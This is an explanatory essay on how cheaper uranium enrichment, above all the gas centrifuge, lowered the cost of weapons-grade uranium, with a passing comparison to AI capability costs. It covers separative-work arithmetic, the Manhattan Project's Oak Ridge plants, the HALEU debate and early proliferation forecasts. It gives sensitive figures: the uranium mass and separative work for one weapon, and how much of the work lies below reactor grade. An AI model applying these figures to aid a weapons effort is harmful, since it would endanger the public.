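# How new enrichment technology made weapons-grade uranium cheaper to produce, and the comparison with AI

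## How much enriched uranium a weapon needs, and how enrichment effort is measured

Uranium enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction, above its natural level of 0.7%. Most power reactors run on uranium at 3% to 5%, while weapon designers prefer 90% or more. The United States built the first large enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War, at very great cost. Later methods have made enrichment far cheaper, above all the gas centrifuge, which spins at high speed to separate isotopes by their small difference in mass. A first nuclear weapon still takes roughly as much uranium as it did in 1945, but a country can now produce that uranium with a much smaller industry. Artificial intelligence (AI) shows a similar trend, since better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of a given capability.

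The difficulty of obtaining uranium for a weapon depends on how much the weapon needs, how much isotope sorting it takes to produce that amount, and what the sorting costs. Only the cost has fallen greatly. Nuclear physics and the designer's skill determine the amount needed. Engineers measure the sorting in separative work units (SWU), which depend only on the quantity of uranium and its concentration of uranium-235 before and after enrichment. A better machine therefore has to do the same number of SWU, but uses less electricity and money for each one.

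The amount of enriched uranium needed for a simple bomb is a fixed danger threshold, meaning a level of capability that remains just as dangerous after others have moved beyond it. The nuclear powers have built weapons far more destructive than the Hiroshima bomb, but an explosion of that size would still kill as many people as before. States can also make weapons from plutonium, which they produce in reactors and extract from the spent fuel, and cheaper enrichment does not affect that route.

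### Isotopes and why they are hard to separate

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, and nearly all the rest is uranium-235. These are isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus readily splits, releasing energy and two or three neutrons that can split other nuclei. This chain reaction continues only if each split, or fission, causes at least one more on average. Uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself because it absorbs too many neutrons without splitting. Removing it therefore makes the reaction easier to sustain and reduces the mass of uranium that a weapon needs.

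The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, classifies uranium enriched to less than 20% as low-enriched and uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched uranium (HEU). Weapons-grade uranium is HEU enriched to about 90% or more. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), gives 93% as the figure that people often cite as ideal. At 20%, he writes, an explosive is possible in theory but hardly practical, because it would need so much material.

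The two isotopes have the same number of electrons and so behave almost identically in chemical reactions, which means the usual ways of purifying a metal can't separate them. Industrial methods have instead relied on their difference in mass. A uranium-235 atom is a little over 1% lighter than a uranium-238 atom. The difference is slightly under 1% between molecules of uranium hexafluoride, the gaseous compound that enrichment plants process.

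In gaseous diffusion, the first large-scale method, compressors push this gas through porous barriers. The lighter molecules move slightly faster and get through slightly more often. Engineers express the gain as a separation factor, which is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream divided by the same ratio in the depleted stream. A factor of 1 would mean no separation. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) puts the factor for diffusion at no more than 1.004. A diffusion plant therefore had to repeat the step many times, with hundreds or thousands of large compressors, which is why it consumed so much electricity. A centrifuge drives the heavier molecules towards its wall and achieves a considerably larger factor at each pass.

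### The separative work unit

An enrichment plant takes in one stream of uranium, the feed, and puts out two. The product contains more uranium-235 than the feed did, and the tails contain less. Since no atoms appear or vanish on the way, the uranium going in must equal the uranium coming out, and the same holds for uranium-235 alone. Let F, P and W be the masses of feed, product and tails (W for waste), and let f, p and w be the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Then:

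F = P + W

f·F = p·P + w·W

Solving the two equations gives the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

F/P = (p − w) / (f − w)

Holdren's example uses natural uranium as feed (f = 0.007) and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails (w = 0.003). A kilogram of reactor fuel enriched to 5% takes 11.75 kg of natural uranium. A kilogram of uranium enriched to 93% takes 0.927/0.004, or about 232 kg.

This balance gives the quantity of raw material but not the effort of sorting it. The measure of effort is the separative work, ΔU, for which Wood and colleagues give the textbook formula:

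ΔU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)]

Here x is the fraction of uranium-235 in a stream, ln is the natural logarithm, and V is the value function, which the physicist Paul Dirac derived. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope, so it measures how well sorted a kilogram of uranium is. Separative work is the total value of the two streams that leave the plant minus the value of the stream that entered. V has no units, so separative work is measured in kilograms, and one SWU is one kilogram of separative work. SWU do not measure energy use, and two plants that perform the same number of SWU can have very different electricity bills.

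For one kilogram of uranium enriched to 93%, the masses are P = 1, W = 230.75 and F = 231.75, and the value function gives V(p) = 2.2246, V(w) = 5.7713 and V(f) = 4.8855. The formula gives about 202 SWU, the figure Holdren also gets from the online calculator of Urenco, a European enrichment company. One kilogram of 5% reactor fuel takes 7.29 SWU on the same assumptions.

Those assumptions matter, because the operator chooses how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails. World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a reference page from the industry's trade body, illustrates the choice for 5% fuel. With tails at 0.25%, a kilogram takes 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kg of natural uranium. With tails at 0.20%, it takes 8.9 SWU but only 9.4 kg. When separative work is cheap and uranium is dear, operators strip the tails further. A figure in SWU per kilogram therefore means little without the tails concentration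 behind it, although once the concentrations are fixed the figure is the same for a diffusion plant of the 1940s and for a modern centrifuge hall. (The computation behind a given AI capability is a less stable measure, since it shrinks as algorithms improve, and this becomes a difficulty for rules written in units of computation.)

According to Holdren, an implosion weapon, the more complex and efficient of the two basic types, needs about 25 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, and the simpler type needs about twice as much. At 202 SWU per kilogram, producing 25 kg takes 5,050 SWU.

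That is a small number by civil industry standards. One large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year by Holdren's estimate, or about 140,000 by the World Nuclear Association's. Either amount would be enough for more than 25 such weapons. The world's enrichment plants had a capacity of 61.5 million SWU a year in 2022, enough to do the work for one weapon in about 45 minutes.

### What the work costs

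The electricity needed for 5,050 SWU depends heavily on the enrichment method. The World Nuclear Association estimates about 2,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU for gaseous diffusion and about 50 for modern centrifuges. Holdren gives 100 to 150 kWh per SWU for modern commercial centrifuges. The table shows the electricity needed for the same 25 kg of uranium at each figure, priced at $0.10 per kWh, which Holdren gives as the current average US industrial price.

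| Method and source | kWh per SWU | Electricity for 5,050 SWU | Cost at $0.10 per kWh | Saving against diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (World Nuclear Association) | 2,500 | 12.6 million kWh | $1.26 million | – |
| Modern centrifuge (World Nuclear Association) | 50 | 0.25 million kWh | $25,000 | 50-fold |
| Modern centrifuge (Holdren) | 100–150 | 0.51–0.76 million kWh | $51,000–76,000 | 17- to 25-fold |

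Depending on the source, the estimated saving in electricity ranges from about seventeen-fold to fifty-fold. Either way, the electricity needed to enrich enough uranium for one weapon is now a minor expense for any government.

Electricity is only part of the cost, because the plant also has to be built. The World Nuclear Association describes enrichment as capital-intensive enough to keep most newcomers out of the market. Commercial prices cover both the plant and the power, so they roughly indicate the total cost for an efficient producer. The spot price per SWU was $160 in 2010, $60 in March 2016 and $92 in March 2022. At those prices, 5,050 SWU would cost between $300,000 and $810,000. For diffusion, the electricity alone would cost $250 per SWU at $0.10 per kWh, more than customers paid for the complete service in any of those years.

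No commercial enricher would sell this service to a state seeking a weapon, and such a state could not match the industry's prices. It would have to develop or acquire centrifuges, train people to run them and accept early machines that perform badly. The market price is best treated as the level that a country's costs approach once it has mastered the technology. Countries with reactors can also justify an inefficient plant on civil grounds. Wood and colleagues calculated that enriching uranium at triple the market price would raise the cost of nuclear electricity by less than 10%, which a government can present as a modest premium for a secure fuel supply.

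### Why most of the work lies below 5%

Enriching uranium to 5%, the level used in reactor fuel, takes more than two-thirds of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Holdren considers a country that already holds 5% reactor fuel and uses it as feed. To make one kilogram at 93%, it needs 19.7 kg of that fuel and another 58 SWU. Producing the fuel had already taken 143.6 SWU, so the country had done 71% of the total of about 202 SWU before it took any step that a civil programme would not also take.

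The reason is that a plant has less material to handle as the concentration rises. It starts with 232 kg of natural uranium for each kilogram of weapons-grade product. By the time the concentration reaches 5%, only 19.7 kg remain, and more than nine-tenths of the original mass, nearly all of it uranium-238, has gone into the tails. Enriching from 5% to 93% therefore involves little uranium, even though it covers most of the percentage range. The World Nuclear Association describes the same reduction for a tonne of natural uranium, which might yield 120 to 130 kg of power-reactor fuel, 26 kg of typical research-reactor fuel, or 5.6 kg of weapons-grade material.

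Uranium that starts at a higher enrichment needs still less work to reach weapons grade. With the tails at 0.3%, the formula gives uranium at 19.75% about nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed to reach 93%. Holdren calculates that the share is 97% for uranium at 60%, the level of the stockpile Iran had built up by 2025.

These proportions explain why governments treat enrichment plants as sensitive even when the plants make only reactor fuel. Wood and colleagues point out that a plant large enough to fuel a single commercial reactor could produce HEU for dozens of weapons a year. The cost of a weapon's uranium has become low, and the proportions also mean that a country with a stock of reactor fuel would have to spend even less.

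### How fixed the threshold is

The IAEA also uses a figure of 25 kg, but with a different meaning. Its safeguards, the inspections and accounting used to detect diversion of nuclear material, are based on a "significant quantity". The agency's glossary defines this as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", allowing for losses in conversion and manufacture. For HEU, it is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, or about 27 kg of uranium enriched to 93%. For low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before use in a weapon, it is 75 kg of contained uranium-235.

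The significant quantity is a tool for planning inspections. Inspectors must visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits without their noticing. Commentators often describe it as the amount in one Nagasaki-type bomb, or as the least that a bomb can contain, but Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, considers both descriptions wrong. Not all authorities use the same values. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg and the IAEA uses 8 kg, because they make different assumptions about the adversary.

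Critics have long held that the IAEA's significant quantities are too high. In August 1994 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, called on the agency to cut its values for plutonium and HEU to one-eighth. It described the existing values as "outdated, technically erroneous, and even dangerous", citing recent seizures of stolen Russian material on the black market and large accounting discrepancies at civil plutonium plants. The IAEA kept its values. Moore explains that any change is difficult in practice because the agency is chronically short of money. Halving the value for plutonium would require inspections about twice as often, and member states would have to agree to pay for them. He still thinks that if someone could divert enough material for a weapon while staying under the present limits, the safeguards system has a gap, and governments should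 keep asking whether they can accept it.

A lower threshold would reduce the figures in the worked example. On the NRDC's view, a weapon might need several times less than 5,050 SWU. The comparison between technologies would stay the same, because a smaller quantity of uranium would also have taken proportionately less work at Oak Ridge, and the cost of each unit of work would still have fallen by the same factor. Critics of the 25 kg figure claim that smaller quantities of uranium are dangerous than the rules assume, which would make the fall in cost more worrying.

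Neither the quantity of uranium a weapon needs nor its concentration has a sharp threshold. Weapon designers prefer 93% because it keeps the mass down, but Holdren notes that uranium at 60% could also make a powerful explosive without further enrichment, though the yield would be lower or the device heavier. "Weapons-grade" therefore refers to the concentration designers prefer, and a state in a hurry might use uranium that falls below it.

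The most active recent debate is about uranium enriched to just under the 20% line. Many designers of new, smaller reactors want high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which usually means uranium enriched to between 10% and just under 20%, though some in the industry start the range at 5%. Most of these designers favour 19.75%, as close to the line as they can practically go. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, published in *Science*, that the line is in the wrong place.

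Kemp and colleagues base part of their case on the history of the 20% limit. In 1954, as the United States prepared to export research reactors, the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos studied how useful uranium of various enrichments would be in a weapon. The US Atomic Energy Commission concluded from the study that fuel below 10% was unusable in any quantity, but that enough fuel between 10% and 20% had "weapon significance". It allowed exports up to 20%, partly because reactors using less enriched fuel would cost its customers more, but only in quantities too small to matter. After another study in the mid-1960s, however, the Commission wrote domestic security rules that exempted any amount of uranium below 20%, and in 1979 its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, adopted 20% as the lower limit of weapons-usable uranium. The reasons remain classified, but Kemp and colleagues suggest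 that HALEU seemed a marginal concern at the time because only research reactors used it, in small amounts, and planners expected plutonium to become the main reactor fuel.

Neither circumstance holds any longer. The plutonium economy never developed, and some of the new reactors would each contain hundreds or thousands of kilograms of HALEU. Knowledge and software useful for weapon design have also spread, so preventing weapons depends more on controlling the material than it once did. Kemp and colleagues therefore asked Congress to order a new review by the weapons laboratories, with independent experts checking the result. Based on public evidence, they proposed keeping power-reactor fuel below 10% to 12% enrichment. Where operators go higher, they wanted large stocks protected in the same way as weapons-usable HEU. That protection aims to prevent theft, while the present rules for HALEU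 aim only to detect it early. They warned that without such limits, countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb".

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, rejected the proposal in an open letter to the journal. It objected mainly to the United States redefining weapons-usable uranium alone, since governments had agreed on the existing definitions together through the IAEA. The society also said that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than sixty years with no evidence that anyone had tried to divert it. It argued that Kemp and colleagues had underestimated the engineering needed to turn such fuel into a weapon, and that doing so was impossible with some fuel types. It called the phrase about days inflammatory and said that a review with a limit of 10% to 12% already in mind would hardly be an open inquiry.

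The sixty-year record is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from reactors that held small amounts of this fuel, and the dispute is about reactors that would hold large amounts. The society's argument about procedure is stronger. Other countries can also make or buy the fuel, and an American rule would not bind them, although Kemp and colleagues would answer that others will follow the American choice. Outsiders can approximate the physics, but the decisive data are secret, so neither side can settle that question in public.

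Both sides wanted an official assessment. Hruby (2025), in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, replied for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that oversees the country's nuclear weapons and does much of its work against their spread. She wrote that the agency was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies, and that such reports are largely classified. She avoided endorsing any single percentage and said the risk depends on the type of reactor and on the quantity, form and enrichment of the fuel. The argument has continued since then. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, asks how much HALEU should trigger the strictest class of physical protection, and argues that nobody has adequately considered what a general move to this fuel would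 mean for terrorism and proliferation.

Reactor programmes are going ahead while the question remains open. In July 2026 the US government made its third round of HALEU allocations, which support a nuclear-powered mission to Mars and a small reactor for the US Air Force, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026). Commercial enrichers are raising enrichment levels more cautiously. Urenco's American subsidiary has produced its first cylinder of fuel enriched above the customary 5%, under a licence that allows up to 10%, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco USA marks first commercial LEU+ production* (2026). That fuel would still be allowed under the limit that Kemp and colleagues proposed.

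## The wartime enrichment plants at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that made the first atomic bombs, built three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge because its leaders did not know which method would work. Estimates of how much cheaper enrichment has become usually start from the cost of those plants. That baseline is high because it includes the extra cost of hurrying, backing several methods at once and doing everything for the first time.

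### Three methods in one chain

The Y-12 plant separated isotopes with magnets. Its machines, called calutrons after the University of California, turned uranium into a beam of charged atoms and sent it between the poles of a magnet. The field bent the paths of lighter atoms more sharply, so the beam split into one stream for each isotope, and cups at the far end collected them. Berkeley Lab's *The Calutron* calls the method simple in principle. The technique appealed to Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who had made his reputation by controlling such beams. A calutron separated the isotopes far more in each pass than a diffusion barrier did, but it handled very little uranium at a time.

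K-25 used gaseous diffusion, which can process uranium in bulk. S-50, the smallest plant, used thermal diffusion. It held liquid uranium hexafluoride between a hot surface and a cold one. The lighter molecules tend to drift towards the hot side, where convection carries them upwards.

The planners had meant K-25 to produce fully enriched uranium by itself. In late summer 1943, when nobody had yet made a satisfactory barrier, they cut its target to about 50% uranium-235 and decided to double Y-12, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. By 1945 the three plants worked in sequence. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, S-50 enriched the uranium to at most 0.9%, K-25 took it to 7% and later to 23% as more of the plant started up, and Y-12 finished it at up to 90%. Uranium that left K-25 at over 20% had already received about nine-tenths of the separative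 work it needed, so Y-12's calutrons had only a small mass left to treat.

The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg of HEU enriched to roughly 80%, according to a comment on Wellerstein (2013), *Inside K-25*, by Stan Norris, a biographer of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. If the plants left 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails, producing that HEU took about 11,000 SWU. The same work would cost about $0.7 million at the March 2016 spot price of $60 per SWU, and about $1.8 million at the 2010 price of $160.

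### Where the money went

The think tank Brookings published the Manhattan Project's spending by site through the end of 1945, based on the official history. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) converted the figures to 2012 dollars in *The price of the Manhattan Project*.

| Site | Work | Spending to end of 1945 | In 2012 dollars | Share of project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-25 | Gaseous diffusion | $512 million | $8.2 billion | 27% |
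| Y-12 | Electromagnetic separation | $478 million | $7.6 billion | 25% |
| S-50 | Thermal diffusion | $16 million | $0.3 billion | 1% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge | Headquarters, utilities, laboratory | $183 million | $2.9 billion | 10% |
| Hanford | Plutonium production | $390 million | $6.2 billion | 21% |
| Los Alamos | Weapon design | $74 million | $1.2 billion | 4% |
| Everything else | Raw materials, research, overhead, heavy water | $237 million | $3.8 billion | 13% |
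| Total | | $1,890 million | $30.1 billion | |

Oak Ridge accounted for 63% of the Manhattan Project's spending and Los Alamos for 4%. Including Hanford and the supporting plants, Wellerstein estimates that about 80% went to producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. He uses this to explain why Germany never came close to a bomb, since its scientists were not far behind in their understanding but never reached industrial production. Spending is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a few thousand scientists cost much less than a factory even when their problem is hard, but it does show that only a rich industrial state could attempt to produce the fissile material.

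The workforce followed the same pattern. According to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, with a couple of thousand at most at Los Alamos and its related sites. He estimates that about half a million people, roughly one American in 250, worked on the project before the war ended. The total is so much larger than the peak because managers had to keep replacing people who left. Builders at Oak Ridge, for example, left at an average rate of 17% a month. The town was planned for 13,000 residents but had 50,000 by the summer of 1944.

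K-25 was the largest of the plants. The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building* describes a U-shaped structure half a mile long and 1,000 feet wide, with 12,000 workers. The building covered about 44 acres (18 hectares). According to the K-25 Virtual Museum's *Power House Area / S-50*, the site had its own coal-fired power station rated at 238,000 kilowatts, compared with 132,000 for the nearby Norris Dam.

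The physicist Cameron Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, found from wartime records that the whole Oak Ridge complex drew an average of 269 megawatts in August 1945, the peak month, which was about 0.9% of national generation. Writers have often exaggerated how much electricity it used. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who supervised the plants, claimed in his 1987 autobiography that they took one-seventh of all the power generated in the United States, and the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* still repeats the claim. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of Oak Ridge's share of the power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power company, which was about one-eighth.

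Another common comparison, that the Oak Ridge diffusion plant (K-25) used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit by 1945, is also doubtful. It appears in R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) and is quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). Y-12 used most of the 269 megawatts, but even if K-25 had used all of it, the comparison would imply that Detroit used only about 90, which is implausibly little for a centre of war industry.

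### How much of the bill was due to the technology

Brookings divides the project's spending by the number of devices built and gets an average of $5 billion each, in 1996 dollars. That fairly describes what the government got for its money by August 1945, but it is a poor estimate of what a bomb's material had to cost, because about 73% of the spending (89% for K-25) went on plant that could go on producing after the first bombs. By 1964, Norris writes, the enlarged diffusion complex at Oak Ridge had made 349 tonnes of uranium-235, enough for about 15,000 weapons at 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium each. Wellerstein looked for the marginal cost of an early bomb, the cost of one more once the factories existed, and concluded that nobody at the time tracked it.

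Nearly half of the roughly $1 billion spent on the three enrichment plants went to methods that the United States soon gave up. Y-12 and S-50 together cost $493 million. After the war, the country tore down S-50 and relied on gaseous diffusion, the method used at K-25, for all its enrichment throughout the Cold War. But without Y-12, K-25 could not have finished the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb by August 1945. The second method saved time and provided insurance, both of which a state with no deadline could do without.

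Haste added costs that nobody can now separate from the rest. Groves's organisation authorised K-25 before gaseous diffusion had produced any enriched samples, and construction began before the design was complete. In January 1944 Groves lost confidence in the barrier he had chosen. He went to the Illinois factory that was about to make it and ordered the new equipment removed so that the factory could make a different barrier. The maker of K-25's pumps had to build a factory for them before it had a precise pump design. In August 1944 the project spent $111 million, its highest monthly total.

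Y-12's early calutrons were unreliable, and the plant used far more electricity than a mature diffusion plant would have. In December 1943 Groves shut down the first set of calutrons because the magnet coils were short-circuiting, and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The second set started in January 1944 and also kept breaking down. By the end of February it had made about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12%. Reed calculates that Y-12 used just over 1.6 billion kWh from November 1943 to July 1945. At the World Nuclear Association's figure of 2,500 kWh per SWU, a mature diffusion plant would have used about 27 million kWh to do all the separative work for the Hiroshima bomb. Y-12 used nearly sixty times that, even though the other two plants did part of the work.

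After these deductions, only K-25 remains. Much of its expense came from the method itself, since a diffusion plant has to pump an enormous volume of gas even if it is built without haste. A country that took its time and copied only K-25 might have spent half as much on enrichment as the United States did, or less if it accepted a smaller plant. It would still have needed a very large factory and a large power supply. To avoid that, it needed a method that separated the isotopes more at each step than diffusion did, without using as much electricity as calutrons.

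### The centrifuge that the project abandoned

The Manhattan Project had such a method, the centrifuge, but dropped it. Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, had separated chlorine isotopes in a high-speed centrifuge by the late 1930s, and the US Navy began paying for his work on uranium in 1940. Many scientists first thought the centrifuge was the best hope for enriching uranium, according to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that in 1941 the government gave the centrifuge nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion. British scientists doubted that anyone could mass-produce such precise machinery, but an American review that November judged the centrifuge practical and further advanced than diffusion.

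By the autumn of 1942, Beams's experimental centrifuge had achieved only 60% of the separation that theory predicted, so even a small plant might need 25,000 machines instead of 6,000. The engineering company Westinghouse was testing a full-scale model, but violent vibration, leaking seals, and broken motors and bearings kept stopping it. On 12 November 1942 the committee overseeing the project chose diffusion and electromagnetic separation for full-scale plants. It left the centrifuge a small research budget, and in January 1944 Groves refused to extend the work.

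Kemp, who also co-wrote the 2008 centrifuge article and the 2024 paper on HALEU, thinks the Manhattan Project could have built a reliable centrifuge. In *The End of Manhattan* (2012), which Wellerstein quotes, he argues that the solutions engineers later used to make the centrifuge reliable all predated the project, and that most dated from around 1900. In his view, the technology and manufacturing of the 1940s were adequate, but the Americans had a flawed preliminary design and stopped before they had fully developed it.

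The best support for Kemp is that a Soviet team fixed the main mechanical faults within about a decade, using no exotic materials. Army records also suggest that the American effort was closer to success than the official account implies. In *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*, Reed examined correspondence from the programme's last weeks and found continuing disagreement about the two methods. One message of December 1943 described a centrifuge plant as "far ahead" of the diffusion plant, K-25. Advice dated 1 January 1944 was to end the centrifuge programme but also to cut back K-25, or even stop it, because Harold Urey, the chemist who had worked on both methods, thought it was further behind. Reed adds that pilot machines had by then come close to the enrichment that theory predicted, and that a full-scale prototype had run at nearly production speed. Gaseous diffusion still lacked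 a proven barrier in January 1944, but the project's leaders kept funding work on the barrier after they stopped funding the centrifuge.

However, the centrifuge was unreliable, and good separation in a short test did not prove that it could run for months. The Nuclear Museum describes Beams's machine as needing huge amounts of energy and breaking down after a short run. Wellerstein, following Kemp, attributes the failure to the project's habit of assigning each method to one laboratory and one leading scientist. That explains only part of it, because Urey's group at Columbia University and engineers at Westinghouse also worked on centrifuges and did not solve the problem. The right combination of components may not have been obvious, even though the components themselves were old. In *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, Kemp (2009) calls the technology "still-immature" at the time the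 Americans abandoned it.

Centrifuges would also have taken too long. The estimates Reed found from December 1943 assumed 30,000 machines, producing 0.4 kg a day by December 1945 and 1 kg a day by September 1946. Even if everything had gone to plan, they would not have produced enough uranium for a bomb until after the war. Groves's decision was reasonable for someone who wanted a weapon as soon as possible.

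Kemp's claim is therefore sound as a description of what the engineering of the day allowed, but much weaker as a criticism of the wartime choice. Only the engineering point matters for the cost baseline. A 1941 estimate put the cost of a centrifuge plant producing 1 kg a day at $44 million, less than a tenth of what K-25 eventually cost. Estimates for untried plants are usually too low, and this one assumed better machines than any that existed, but the plant could have cost several times the estimate and still been cheaper than K-25. So part of the barrier that Oak Ridge seemed to demonstrate was a lack of knowledge, and would last only until someone acquired it.

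### The countries that built diffusion plants

The United States expanded Oak Ridge and opened two more diffusion plants in the mid-1950s, at Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. At first, other countries that wanted large amounts of enriched uranium also built diffusion plants. The Soviet Union built its first near Sverdlovsk in the Urals, Britain at Capenhurst, France at Pierrelatte and China at Lanzhou. Argentina built a much smaller one in the 1980s.

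A gaseous diffusion plant needed a chemical industry that could handle a highly corrosive gas, a factory that could make acres of barrier, and a large, uninterrupted supply of electricity. The wartime load at Oak Ridge was under 1% of American generation, but it would have been nearly 9% in a country with a tenth of America's capacity. Builders in other countries also had to work out the barrier largely for themselves, because the United States kept gaseous diffusion secret even after it declassified the electromagnetic method in the early 1950s. Britain had an advantage because it had championed diffusion during the war, and China had Soviet help until 1960. Wellerstein cites estimates that the whole Soviet bomb project used about 600,000 people, close to the American total.

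Plants on this scale were hard to hide because they needed large buildings and a lot of power. Intelligence services looked for these signs because enrichment gives off no marker comparable to krypton-85, a gas released by plutonium production that aircraft can sample from far away. In the 1950s a Soviet magazine printed a photograph taken inside an electrical station near Sverdlovsk. According to Wellerstein, who draws on an account by the intelligence officer Henry Lowenhaupt, analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency spent several months matching the switching board in the picture to the plants and towns it served. They discovered a diffusion plant by tracing a large amount of electricity that they could not otherwise account for.

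Analysts could find a plant without knowing how well it was working. American intelligence had identified the Lanzhou site years before China's first nuclear test in October 1964, but analysts wrongly expected the bomb to use plutonium rather than enriched uranium. Still, governments could see that a rival was building such a plant, usually years before it produced anything, so they had time to respond. Kemp argues that centrifuges remove this warning because a secret centrifuge programme is enormously difficult to detect.

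## The Soviet centrifuge and the American forecasts it prompted

The first reliable gas centrifuge came from the Soviet Union, where captive German and Austrian scientists worked on it after the Second World War. American officials learned of the work in the mid-1950s. By early 1960 they believed that twenty or more countries had the skills to develop such machines, and that a plant making weapons-grade uranium could be small enough to hide. They spent the rest of that year trying to control the technology.

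### Work in captivity

Max Steenbeck, who led the centrifuge group, had directed research for a division of the German company Siemens. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein writes in *Where Those Reactors and Centrifuges Came From* that the Soviets arrested Steenbeck and put him in a concentration camp in Poland. From there he wrote to the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, explaining his scientific background. He ended up at Sukhumi in Georgia, where other German groups were trying to separate isotopes by different methods. Steenbeck began with a few people and some outdated Soviet centrifuges that could not have separated uranium isotopes. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist who had served in the German air force, joined him in the summer of 1946.

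For some years the work looked unpromising. In June 1955 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wrote up an interview with a returned prisoner, possibly a machinist, who had worked on the project in the late 1940s. He had seen little progress, and he remembered a German colleague saying that nobody could expect industry ever to use the centrifuge. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) includes the declassified interview. But by the time the Germans went home, the team had a machine that ran efficiently without breaking down and was far simpler than anything under development in the United States or West Germany. The changes that made it reliable were modest and used long-known engineering.

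Historians disagree about how much the captives contributed to the Soviet nuclear programme. In *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, Oleynikov (2000) notes that Americans in the 1950s tended to credit a few captured Germans with whatever the Soviets achieved. Soviet research on centrifuge separation went back to the mid-1930s, and the critical advance of early 1952 followed a proposal by Soviet experts. But Oleynikov has also said that the Germans at Sukhumi transformed the uranium fuel industry.

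The Soviet authorities let the Germans' knowledge become outdated before releasing them. According to the CIA, they took every German at Sukhumi off classified work in the autumn of 1952 and sent the first group home in March 1955, after about two and a half years of "cooling off". Steenbeck was among the last to leave. Zippe was released in 1956, and Wellerstein writes that Zippe got out early by offering to help commercialise the centrifuge in Europe.

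The precaution failed in Zippe's case. He carried no notes or reports, but "I had it in my head," he recalled, according to Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. At a meeting in Amsterdam in 1957, he was astonished to find Western researchers far behind his old team, and he decided to share what he knew. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, brought him to Washington that year for a full briefing. The next year it recruited him to rebuild the Soviet machine at the University of Virginia, where Jesse Beams had done his wartime research. Zippe succeeded within about two years, working on an unclassified project in a small laboratory. Officials then asked him to become an American citizen and join the secret programme, but he resisted because the idea reminded him too much of his time in the Soviet Union.

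American planners had shown little interest in centrifuges since the war. According to Kemp, they had decided that centrifuges were no alternative to the diffusion plants they already owned, and changed their minds only when the Soviet advances suggested that centrifuges might compete directly with diffusion.

### The forecast of February 1960

In early February 1960 the AEC briefed officials from the CIA, the White House and the State and Defense Departments. Its research director, Paul McDaniel, told them that a centrifuge plant making 500 kg of HEU a year, enough for about ten weapons, would be relatively cheap and within the reach of twenty countries. If the HEU were enriched to 93%, with tails at 0.3%, that output would take about 101,000 SWU a year, less than the fuel for one large power reactor needs today.

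On 26 February three analysts at Union Carbide, the company that managed the Oak Ridge laboratory for the AEC, finished a longer study of the same question. They concluded that it would "not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant that could supply a few weapons. They sorted countries into three classes by industrial development and estimated how long each class would need:

- Class X countries were highly industrial and had modern education systems. The analysts named West Germany and Sweden, and thought such a country could be producing HEU in about 5 years.
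- Class Y countries had limited industry, as Israel and Brazil did. They would need about 6.5 years.
- Class Z countries, such as Cuba and Egypt, had little industry or technical skill. They would need about 8 years.

A class Z country would need help from a class X country and would find it difficult to keep its plant completely secret. Countries in the other classes could manage without help. The analysts thought a small plant would be particularly hard to detect in an industrial country, where one more modest building would attract no attention.

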